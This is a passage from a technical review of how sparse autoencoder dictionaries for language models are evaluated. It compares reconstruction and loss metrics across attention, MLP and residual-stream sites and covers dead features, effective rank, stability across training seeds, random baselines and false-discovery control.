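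Residual streams contain vectors like this, often at the first token of a text, so the choice of which tokens to exclude matters more there than at other sites. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which covers dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and models up to GPT-4, avoids the problem by scaling every input vector to unit length before encoding it and measuring the error. Each token then has roughly equal weight, but the score no longer reflects whether the dictionary reproduced a vector's length accurately. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations at a site by one fixed number, so the long vectors remain longer than the others. Both methods then divide the reconstruction error by the error of predicting the mean, but the resulting scores aren't comparable because the inputs were scaled differently.

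Reconstruction error also depends on the length of the text. Lieberum and colleagues found that in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, error starts near zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. It is essentially flat after 100 tokens for attention dictionaries and levels off more gradually for residual dictionaries. For MLP dictionaries, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines a little. An evaluation on short passages would therefore favor some sites over others. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses contexts of only 64 tokens.

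Delta loss has a different weakness. It averages gains and losses, so they can cancel out. Suppose splicing lowers the model's probability for the correct token from 0.5 to 0.25 at one position and raises it from 0.25 to 0.5 at another. The delta loss is zero, though both probabilities have changed by a factor of two. Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing base-model dictionaries into the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B sometimes lowered the loss on users' prompts. They attribute this to post-training, which does not teach a model to predict what users write, so the tuned model is not necessarily good at it. The KL divergence between the predictions before and after splicing would detect such changes, because it compares whole distributions and cannot be negative.

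Delta loss also depends on how well the model tolerates errors. He, Shu and colleagues inserted one of their residual dictionaries at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. At the same sparsity, it raised the base model's loss by 0.162 and the instruction-tuned model's by 0.090. They point out that the smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean the dictionary suits the instruction-tuned model better, since the task may be more robust to the disturbance.

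### How the denominator can reverse a ranking

Loss recovered has all the weaknesses of delta loss and one more. It divides the increase in loss caused by the reconstruction by the increase from zeroing the site, which varies enormously between sites. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Site | Delta loss | Rise in loss from zeroing the site | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.02 | 0.10 | 80% |
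| Residual stream | 0.20 | 8 | 97.5% |

The residual dictionary does ten times as much damage and gets the better score.

Measured losses show the same effect even within one kind of site. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists all three losses for dictionaries on the MLP outputs of Pythia-2.8B, whose clean loss is 1.9698. Three of its baseline dictionaries, all with 196,608 features, compare as follows.

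| MLP layer | L0 | Delta loss | Rise in loss from zeroing the site | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.5 | 0.0125 | 0.0762 | 83.6% |
| 16 | 54.9 | 0.0094 | 0.0400 | 76.5% |
| 20 | 269.2 | 0.0088 | 0.1324 | 93.4% |

Replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raises the model's loss by a third more at layer 4 than at layer 16. The layer 4 dictionary still scores seven points higher, because removing the activations entirely raises the loss more at layer 4. The dictionaries at layers 16 and 20 raise the loss by almost the same amount, but their scores differ by 17 points.

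The gap is far wider between an MLP output and the residual stream. Zeroing the MLP output at layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B raises the loss by 0.04. According to the Neuronpedia entry discussed earlier, ablating the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B raises the loss by 9.50. The dictionary at that Gemma site has a delta loss of 0.11, so its loss recovered is 99%. The same delta loss at the Pythia site would give a loss recovered of minus 175%.

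In an appendix, Kissane and colleagues warn that they expect residual dictionaries to have much higher percentages even where splicing does more harm, and they recommend recording the raw losses as well. Some researchers, they add, would prefer to replace the activation with its mean or with an activation from another text, since zero may be an unnaturally harsh baseline. That is reasonable, but using either baseline wouldn't make the sites comparable. Lieberum and colleagues write that mean ablation also does far more harm at the residual stream than at a single layer.

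### What each suite reports

Lieberum and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They trained all three kinds of dictionary on the same text for the same number of tokens and plotted fidelity against L0 for each site, so a reader can compare the sites at any given sparsity. As mentioned earlier, residual dictionaries have higher delta loss at roughly equal FVU, and the curves show this consistently for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

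McDougall and colleagues report the same result for Gemma 3, but the caption of the figure they cite for it mentions only residual dictionaries for the 1B model. Their claim may well be correct, though it adds less evidence than a second full set of curves would.

He, Shu and colleagues report the opposite for Llama 3.1 8B. They found that, on 50 million held-out tokens, residual dictionaries "generally outperform" those at other positions on L0, explained variance and delta loss. The L0 comparison means little, since the training procedure sets the number of active features in advance. The explained variance comparison also favours any site with a large mean activation, because their formula does not subtract the mean. The claim about delta loss is more interesting. They define it as a plain difference between two losses, as Lieberum and colleagues do.

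For Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, He, Wang and colleagues also found that residual and MLP dictionaries recover the model's performance better than attention dictionaries. In the 1.7B model, residual and MLP dictionaries recover most of the performance in the first two layers, do much worse around layers 2 to 4, and improve again towards the end of the network.

Their reconstruction scores do not follow the same order. In the 4B model, explained variance is high at the residual and attention sites and notably lower for MLP outputs in the intermediate layers, yet the MLP dictionaries recover performance better than the attention ones. In the 1.7B model, raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 improves recovery but has little effect on explained variance. One possible reason is that a few very long vectors dominate the variance, as in the example above. He, Wang and colleagues do not mention excluding any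 tokens, which leaves this explanation open, but they do not test it.

Kissane and colleagues trained only attention dictionaries, so their table can't be used to rank the sites. Besides the GPT-2 Small scores given earlier (76% to 99% of the loss recovered, averaging 85%), it includes a score of 75% for one layer of the first-generation Gemma 2B. The dictionary with the highest score has only 3 features active, and the one with the lowest has 90. The table has no raw losses, so a reader can't tell how large an increase in loss a score represents. At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which scores 76%, the delta loss would be 0.012 if zeroing the layer raises the loss by 0.05, and 0.12 if it raises the loss by 0.5.

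Kissane and colleagues say limited compute probably left them far from the best trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, so these scores shouldn't be treated as the best an attention dictionary can do. They aimed for about 20 active features and 80% recovered because an earlier dictionary for an MLP layer had similar figures.

### Why a small output tolerates a large error

Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that residual dictionaries have higher delta loss because a single layer's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in reconstructing that output is small relative to the whole stream.

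To see the size of the effect, suppose an attention output has a tenth of the norm of the residual stream, so its squared norm is a hundredth of the stream's. Take the mean activation to be zero at both sites, and let both dictionaries have an FVU of 0.2. As a share of the stream's squared norm, the errors are

$$\text{attention: } 0.2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.002, \qquad \text{residual: } 0.2 \times 1^2 = 0.2 .$$

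At an equal FVU of 0.2, the residual dictionary adds a hundred times as much squared error to the stream as the attention dictionary does. To match the attention dictionary's error, it would need an FVU of 0.002, which means explaining 99.8% of the variance. An attention dictionary with no features, which always outputs the mean, has an FVU of 1 but a squared error of 0.01, a twentieth of the residual dictionary's 0.2.

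A low delta loss can mean little at an attention or MLP site. In the Pythia example, deleting the output of layer 16's MLP raises the loss by 0.04, less than half the delta loss of the Gemma 2 residual dictionary that scores 99%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows that deleting a site's output can look better on delta loss alone than replacing it with a good dictionary's reconstruction. The Gemma Scope ranking is therefore good evidence that splicing in an attention dictionary disrupts the model less than splicing in a residual one, but not that attention dictionaries describe their site better, and the roughly equal FVU suggests that they don't.

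The conjecture should hold less well in early layers. The stream tends to grow with depth, so an early attention output may be a larger part of it. If the attention output has half the stream's norm, the attention error in the example rises from 0.002 to 0.05. Size is also an imperfect guide to importance, since a later layer may depend heavily on a small component in a particular direction.

He, Shu and colleagues offer a different conjecture about the same observation. They suggest that several layers write parts of one feature, which they call cross-layer superposition. Each layer's output then contains only part of the feature, which may add noise when an SAE trains on that layer alone. The two ideas are compatible because an SAE for a single layer could be harder to train, and so have larger errors, while those errors still do less harm.

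The explanation from He, Wang and colleagues contradicts the Gemma Scope conjecture. They suggest that attention outputs are closely tied to relations between tokens, so errors there may affect the model's behaviour more. To test the two explanations, a researcher could measure the squared change that splicing in each dictionary makes to the residual stream just after the site, as a share of the stream's squared norm, and plot delta loss against it. If the size of the change is what matters, attention and residual dictionaries should fall on about the same curve. If attention errors are especially harmful, the attention dictionaries should lie above that curve. Adding random vectors of the same lengths as the SAE errors at both sites would show whether the direction of the errors also matters.

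### What could explain the disagreement

The three suites with a full comparison of sites differ in many ways at once.

| | Lieberum and colleagues | He, Shu and colleagues | He, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2, base | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Qwen3, instruction-tuned |
| Better site on behaviour | Attention | Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Behavioural measure | Rise in loss | Rise in loss | "Recovery", without a formula |
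| Attention site | Before $W_O$ | Probably after $W_O$ | After $W_O$ |
| Second normalisation, on the layer's output | Yes | No | No |
| Active features | A range, plotted as curves | About 50 | 80 or 160 |
| Attention dictionary width | 16K to 131K | 32K and 128K | 16K and 65K |
| Training text | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | SlimPajama | FineWeb-Edu |
| Rescaling before training | One factor per site and layer | One factor per site and layer | None described |

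He, Wang and colleagues call their measure "Delta LM loss", the usual name for the raw rise in loss, but they describe it as the extent to which the model's original performance can be recovered after splicing. They give no formula and name no ablation baseline. If they plotted the raw rise, their result contradicts the one for Gemma. The same is true if they plotted the clean loss divided by the spliced loss, because for a single model this ratio ranks dictionaries in the same order as the raw rise. If they plotted loss recovered relative to zeroing the site, the two results may not conflict. Both rankings hold in the invented example, where the attention dictionary does a tenth of the damage but recovers 80% of the loss, compared with 97.5% for the residual-stream dictionary.

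Their wording fits the loss-recovered metric better, since they consistently describe dictionaries as recovering performance. This is the simplest explanation for the Qwen3 result, but it remains a guess until they publish the formula or the losses.

It cannot explain the Llama result, because He, Shu and colleagues measure the raw rise in loss. But that result calls for caution in the middle layers. Their layer 15 residual dictionary raises the base model's loss by 0.162, so an attention dictionary at the same depth would have to raise it by more than that to be the less faithful of the two. In the Gated SAE tables for Pythia-2.8B, deleting an MLP output entirely raises the loss by only 0.04 to 0.13 at layers 4, 12, 16 and 20. If attention layers in the middle of Llama are about as dispensable, an attention dictionary that did worse than the residual one would also do worse than deleting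 the attention output. That can happen, but it would point to a failure in training. The word "generally" also leaves room for the ranking to hold in early layers and not in later ones. The suite's weights are public, so anyone can check with the three runs described above.

Training after $W_O$ is a poor explanation for why the Qwen3 attention dictionaries do badly. It should help them, since only an SAE trained there minimises the error that enters the residual stream. $W_O$ also mixes the heads, but this should not make sparse reconstruction harder, because applying $W_O$ to the decoder directions of an exact sparse code for $z$ gives an equally sparse, exact code for the output.

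**Normalisation.** Gemma 2's second normalisation corrects reconstructions that are simply too short. If a reconstruction points in exactly the right direction but has only 55% of the true length, its squared error is $0.45^2$, or about 0.20, and rescaling removes all of it. But the error of a well-fitted reconstruction is mostly at right angles to the reconstruction itself. At an FVU of 0.2, the reconstruction then has $\sqrt{0.8}$ of the true length, and restoring its length gives a squared error of

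$$2 - 2\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.21 .$$

Rescaling makes this error slightly worse. This calculation assumes that every coordinate has the same learned gain, which may not be true. The second normalisation can therefore help Gemma's attention dictionaries substantially only if those dictionaries shrink their outputs. It may still limit the damage on tokens where a reconstruction is far too long.

The Qwen3 suite uses the same target L0 of 80 or 160 active features at every site. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the residual stream may need more features than a single attention component. If so, using the same L0 should favour attention. Lieberum and colleagues also measured how evenly the active features share the effect on the correct token's score. This evenness changes with L0, most strongly for residual dictionaries, so the number of features that account for most of the effect can differ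 between sites even when L0 is the same.

**Width and training.** He, Wang and colleagues found that their attention dictionaries with 65,000 features recover performance less stably than those with 16,000. At layer 2, the wider ones also have unusually low explained variance. They attribute this to features splitting into finer and less consistent ones. But a wide dictionary can contain a narrow one and leave the remaining features unused, so its best possible reconstruction at a given L0 is at least as good. If it reconstructs worse at the same L0, it was not trained to its optimum.

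Poor training is a plausible cause of the low attention scores. Activation norms can vary by orders of magnitude between sites, so Lieberum and colleagues rescale activations before using the same hyperparameters at every site. He, Wang and colleagues also use one set of hyperparameters but describe no rescaling. If attention outputs are much smaller than residual vectors, settings that work for the residual stream may work poorly for attention outputs. A difference in scale wouldn't explain the Llama result, since He, Shu and colleagues do rescale.

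**Training text and model.** Both the text and the model's post-training affect the scores. Lieberum and colleagues found the lowest delta loss on formulaic mathematics problems and the highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection. He, Wang and colleagues score instruction-tuned models on FineWeb-Edu, which is educational web text. Neither the text nor the instruction tuning obviously explains why attention scores worse than the other sites, and instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation because Llama Scope has the same ranking on a base model.

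The published results cannot separate the effects of two of these differences. Both Gemma suites have attention dictionaries before $W_O$ and a second normalisation, and both report lower delta loss for attention. The Llama and Qwen3 suites have neither (assuming that Llama Scope's site is after $W_O$), and their results favour the residual stream. The arguments above make it doubtful that either difference explains the change in ranking, but none of these papers varies one while holding the other fixed. The effects of rescaling, training text and instruction tuning on the ranking of sites are also untested.

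### What a fair comparison must report

A comparison of sites should start with the raw losses for the clean, spliced, zero-ablated and mean-ablated runs. Readers can then calculate delta loss and loss recovered against either baseline, and see whether a dictionary does better than deleting the site. The comparison should also include the KL divergence, which reveals changes in the model's predictions that cancel out in the average loss.

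The paper should state the FVU formula, including whether it subtracts the mean and whether it scales each vector separately. It should also report how much the reconstruction error changes the residual stream, as a share of the stream's squared norm. For an attention site before $W_O$, this requires first passing the error through $W_O$ and any normalisation. In the worked example, two dictionaries have the same FVU, but this share is 0.002 for one and 0.2 for the other.

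Each of these numbers depends on sparsity, so comparing sites requires a curve over several values of L0 for each site, measured with the same text, context length and excluded tokens. A paper making this comparison should include its treatment of excluded positions, both during splicing and in the averages. It should also report the number of training tokens, any rescaling, and the number of live features, because nominal width can mislead. In the Pythia dictionary at layer 20, only 17% of the 196,608 features, or about 34,000, were alive. Several training runs per site would show whether the difference between sites is larger than the difference between runs at the same site.

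The comparison is still uneven, because a residual dictionary reconstructs the combined output of many layers and an attention dictionary reconstructs the output of one. A more equal test of a model's first 13 blocks would splice dictionaries into all 26 attention and MLP layers at once and compare the result with a single residual dictionary after the last of them. If each of the 26 added an error of 0.002 of the stream's squared norm, and the errors were uncorrelated and passed through later layers unchanged, the total would be 0.052, against 0.2 for the residual dictionary in the example. In practice, later layers would receive inputs already distorted by the earlier dictionaries, so the total could be much larger. Measuring delta loss one dictionary at a time can't show how much larger.

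## Checking the dictionary: dead features, retraining and chance

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can have nearly equal FVU and delta loss and still contain different features. Before drawing a conclusion from one feature, an analyst needs to know whether a second training run would also have found it, and whether an untrained model would have produced something similar. A simpler check is to count how many features ever activate, because attention dictionaries often contain many that never do.

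### Effective rank

Wang, Ge and colleagues, in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, count a feature as dead if it does not activate on any of 10 million tokens. Such a feature uses memory and compute but never contributes to a reconstruction. They link the many dead features in attention dictionaries to the shape of the activations, which they summarise with a measure called effective rank.

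To compute it, stack the activation vectors of many tokens into a matrix, subtract the mean, and find the singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$. Each one measures how widely the activations spread along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of their shares:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

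For singular values 4, 4, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.19, and the effective rank is about 3.3 out of 4. Four equal values would give exactly 4. Effective rank gives weak directions more weight than variance does because it doesn't square the singular values. In this example, the effective rank is well above 2 even though the two strong directions hold 94% of the variance.

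Wang and colleagues collected 10 million activation vectors per site, mostly from Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs (after $W_O$), and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Their appendix has exceptions to this pattern, which they describe as universal. In the middle layer of Qwen3 4B, the residual stream has a lower effective rank (990) than the attention output (1,122). The same is true of Qwen3 8B on code from GitHub, but not on Chinese web text. The attention output still has a lower effective rank than the MLP output in every case they list.

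They also kept only the strongest singular directions of an activation and ran the model on the result. Attention outputs needed 39.1% of their dimensions to recover 99% of the loss, compared with 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The 99% threshold is also stricter for attention outputs than for the residual stream, because zeroing an attention output raises the loss much less and the missing 1% is therefore a smaller amount of loss.

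Part of the collapse comes from the output matrix. Along a unit direction $u$ in the residual stream, the variance of the projected output $a = W_O z$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(u \cdot a) = \lVert v \rVert_2^2 \;\mathrm{Var}(\hat{v} \cdot z), \qquad v = W_O^{\top} u, \quad \hat{v} = v / \lVert v \rVert_2 .$$

The first factor is how much $W_O$ stretches or shrinks the variance of the head outputs, and the second is that variance itself. If the head outputs have variance 1 along $\hat{v}$ and $v$ has length 0.1, only 0.01 is left. Wang and colleagues found that the strongest directions of $a$ mostly reflect the head outputs, while $W_O$ accounts for most of the decline among the weakest. The collapse should therefore be milder before $W_O$, where the Gemma Scope attention dictionaries are trained. Wang and colleagues' explanation for the collapse is that heads write to overlapping directions. In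 a standard transformer, the head dimensions add up to exactly the width of the residual stream, so any overlap leaves part of that space unused.

### Dead features by site

In the public Llama Scope dictionaries, low effective rank is strongly associated with more dead features. The low-rank sites with many dead features are the attention outputs at every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers. Wang and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B at several widths and sparsities. The dictionaries with 32,768 features had the following shares of dead features.

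| Layer and site | Effective rank (of 4,096) | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

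The gap between the sites is large at every layer, but effective rank can't fully explain how many features are dead. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32, nearly half the features are dead at one layer and almost none at the other. Among the attention outputs, layer 23 has a higher effective rank than layer 15 but more dead features at two of the three sparsities.

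Widening a dictionary adds fewer live features than the increase in size would suggest. At layer 7 with an L0 of 32, going from 16,384 to 65,536 attention features raised the number of live ones only from about 2,500 to about 3,900.

He, Shu and colleagues wrote that dead features were rarely an issue in Llama Scope. The table doesn't directly contradict them, because it covers new dictionaries trained on a different schedule. Llama Scope's training began with a high $K$ and lowered it gradually, which lets more features activate early on. Their statement may also be true of the suite as a whole if the dead features are concentrated at one of its three sites. But given the pattern in the released dictionaries, a statement about the whole suite can't be used to judge a particular attention dictionary. Anyone using one can run 10 million tokens through it and count the dead features.

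### Starting from the active subspace

In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction loss updates only the $K$ features that are active on a token. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has, on average, 19% of its squared length inside a 768-dimensional subspace. If the activations vary mostly within that subspace, most of each feature's random starting direction lies outside it and does little to help reconstruct them. Features that start with more overlap are active early, and training turns them further towards the data. The others rarely reach the top $K$, so the loss rarely updates them.

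This account is plausible, though Wang and colleagues don't demonstrate each step. Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, changes only the starting point:

1. Collect a sample of activations and subtract the mean.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition and keep the strongest $d_{\text{init}}$ directions as the columns of a matrix $V$. The default is 768 of 4,096.
3. Draw random decoder directions and project each one onto the subspace, replacing $d_i$ with $V V^{\top} d_i$.
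4. Copy the decoder directions into the encoder and train as usual, leaving the features free to move out of the subspace.

For the attention output at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, the averages over three runs were:

| Training method | Dead features | Normalised squared error | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| TopK with auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
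| TopK with active subspace initialisation | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

The auxiliary loss trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Reviving almost half the dictionary lowers delta loss by only 0.0005, so a dictionary can have a good splicing score even when many of its features are dead. The new features seem to be of ordinary quality. In blind ratings, 31 of 50 features from the new method had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions, compared with 30 of 50 from standard training.

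In the paper, the share of dead features fell from 87% to under 1% in an attention dictionary with a million features. At that scale, initialisation alone left more dead features than the auxiliary loss did, though reconstruction was better. Getting below 1% also required SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a feature's weights and momentum only when the feature is active. Ordinary Adam keeps momentum for inactive features, which can cause a damaging jump when one activates.

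The method also fails when training begins with many active features and reduces the number later, as in Llama Scope. Wang and colleagues saw the directions drift out of the subspace during a long dense phase in JumpReLU training. They recommend training in the reduced space until L0 reaches its target, then switching to the full space. On the residual stream at layer 15, the method made little difference.

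A control with random subspaces made training worse, so the benefit comes from matching the data, not from having fewer dimensions. But this doesn't prove that low rank causes dead features, because the experiment changes where training starts, not the rank of the activations. SparseAdam also reduces dead features without changing either. The paper calls low rank "a key cause" in its conclusion, but says in its discussion of limitations that the causal mechanism is unresolved and may involve optimisation dynamics or competition between features.

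### Retraining from another random start

A live feature may still depend on the SAE's random initialisation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match features one-to-one between the two dictionaries, maximising total cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cos
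ine similarities were at least 0.7.

Two dictionaries of 32,768 features, trained on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Across nine such dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. For dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%.

Dictionary width accounts for some of this. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports cross-seed matches of 91.8% for 512 features, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768, though the widest dictionary also has twice as many active features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a dictionary with 15 features, trained on sentence-level activations from layer 16 of a 7B reasoning model, and 93.3% of its features were consistent across five seeds.

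Paulo and Belrose found higher overlap for MLP outputs than for the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia. They did not test attention outputs. They also warn that when Gemma Scope features are matched across layers, some of the agreement may come from a shared starting point, because every dictionary in the suite began from the same seed, according to a personal communication from its developers.

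A feature without a counterpart in another run can still be meaningful. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activations well, but a second run had no similar feature. An analyst who searches only one dictionary for a concept can therefore miss it by chance.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another training run. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if one of that run's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.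 This criterion ignores the encoder, which makes it easier to meet than Paulo and Belrose's, so the two papers' percentages aren't directly comparable.

The unstable features have less effect on the model's output. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for this difference by removing four unstable features for every stable one, but found that removing the stable features still had a much greater effect on reconstruction and next-token loss. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic explanations and 11% of those for stable features.

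Much of the instability seems to arise because training runs divide the same space differently. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle in a plane, and a dictionary has three features for them. One run might place the features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. By symmetry, both reconstruct the activations equally well. But the closest features from the two runs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of them match, even though both runs found the same plane.

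In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the decoder directions of unstable features had an effective rank of about 59% to 65% of the full dimension, compared with about 80% for stable ones. The subspace from one seed also fitted those from other seeds well. In a synthetic test with 20 features in a two-dimensional subspace, TopK dictionaries recovered those features inconsistently, with a reappearance rate of about 0.25. The test shows that packing many features into a low-dimensional subspace is enough to make them unstable, but not that this explains every unstable feature in a language model.

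More training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. Switching from TopK to ReLU had a larger effect. At similar sparsity, only 0.3% of the ReLU dictionary's features were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Among TopK dictionaries, allowing more active features improved reconstruction but increased instability, so better reconstruction isn't evidence that features are more dependable.

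One practical answer is to combine dictionaries from several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the dictionaries' features, removed near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear and briefly trained the result. Explained variance stayed close to that of an ordinary dictionary, but the method requires several training runs instead of one.

Features from two training runs of a sparse autoencoder can match in direction but differ in their effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether removing each of the two matched features changes the output in the same way. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. A study of a language model could report both the share of features that match in direction and the share of matched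 pairs that pass the test.

### Training on more data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the data rather than the seed. They compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the shares of features that met the rule were:

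| Activations used | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch, so individual tokens can have more or fewer. After 25 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but five in six BatchTopK features still had no close match. A researcher who stopped training when the reconstruction curve flattened would have a dictionary of mostly different features.

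The study has no second 500-million run with a new seed, so it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement more data would remove. Some of the agreement may also come from a shared initialisation. Of three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, two have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). If the runs were initialised independently, the chance of each such match would be one in tens of thousands. Ghosh and colleagues do not report whether the runs shared an initialisation, but if the runs did, the figures would overstate what independent training would reproduce.

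This matters most for their weaker measure, which requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings choose the same partner. At 5 million activations, 66.6% of BatchTopK features passed it. But two paired features can pass and still represent quite different things. In one ReLU example with moderate similarity, a feature for medical topics such as cancer was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

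### What a random model or dictionary can achieve

A feature could also appear in every run because it reflects the text rather than anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK dictionaries on the residual streams of Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and of versions of each model with random weights, some of which kept the trained embeddings. In a separate control, they gave each occurrence of a token fresh random noise as its embedding.

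A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per dictionary. It then used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in new text. For the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had similar scores, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider for the small models.

Features from a random network can get high explanation scores because the same word always has the same embedding, and the residual stream carries that embedding forward. But in trained models, features respond to a wider range of tokens at later layers, while in random models they mostly remain tied to one or a few tokens. A high explanation score for a feature such as "the word *space*" is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned, particularly in the residual stream.

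Retraining is a better way to tell the two apart. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the explanation scores could still be high.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the dictionary instead. Their main dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with further tests at layer 19 and at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. One baseline freezes the decoder directions at random values, another freezes the encoder, and a "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder direction move only while its cosine with its starting point stays at or above 0.8. The paper summarises the comparison with these scores:

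| Test | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that the tests are lenient, but not that trained features are random, because the baselines still learn a good deal. At a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, a soft-frozen feature can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, and the dictionary can combine such components from 73,728 features.

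These baselines would probably fail the seed test. Two features that start at right angles and both move as far as allowed towards the same third direction end up with a cosine of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues did not run the seed test, but it would be a useful addition because a reproducible feature must have moved away from its random start.

They tested recovery directly on synthetic data, with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. If every run finds the same common features, a dictionary can therefore be consistent across seeds and still omit most of the rare ones.

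### Controlling false discoveries

Chance also enters when an analyst searches thousands of features for some that predict a label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every feature an artificial copy. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but carry no extra information about the label. A classifier then receives both sets. If its coefficients for feature $j$ and its copy are $\beta_j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$, the score is

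$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j| .$$

A feature with no link to the label beyond what the other features already provide is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method selects every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold satisfying

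$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le 0.1 .$$

Enkhbayar applied this to a residual dictionary at layer 3 of Pythia 70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. He tested the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in the dictionary, and selected 129 at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored $-0.158$ or lower.

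The paper concludes that about 75% of the tested features are noise or spurious correlations, but this does not follow. A feature for commas or place names may be real without helping to predict whether a reviewer liked a film. Two features that carry the same information about sentiment can also each look unnecessary when the other is present. Enkhbayar treats strongly negative scores as a sign of misleading features, but some scores will be negative by chance, and the method uses these to set the threshold.

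The guarantee also needs an accurate model of how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar uses a Gaussian, but SAE activations are never negative and often zero. Even if the guarantee holds, the 10% is an average over repetitions, so the rate for this set of 129 could be higher. Enkhbayar ran the experiment with one random seed and reports accuracy only on the training data. Finally, the test checks whether features are associated with a label, not what role they play in the model's computation, so a feature for the word "terrible" in an untrained model would probably pass.

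### Attention sites remain untested

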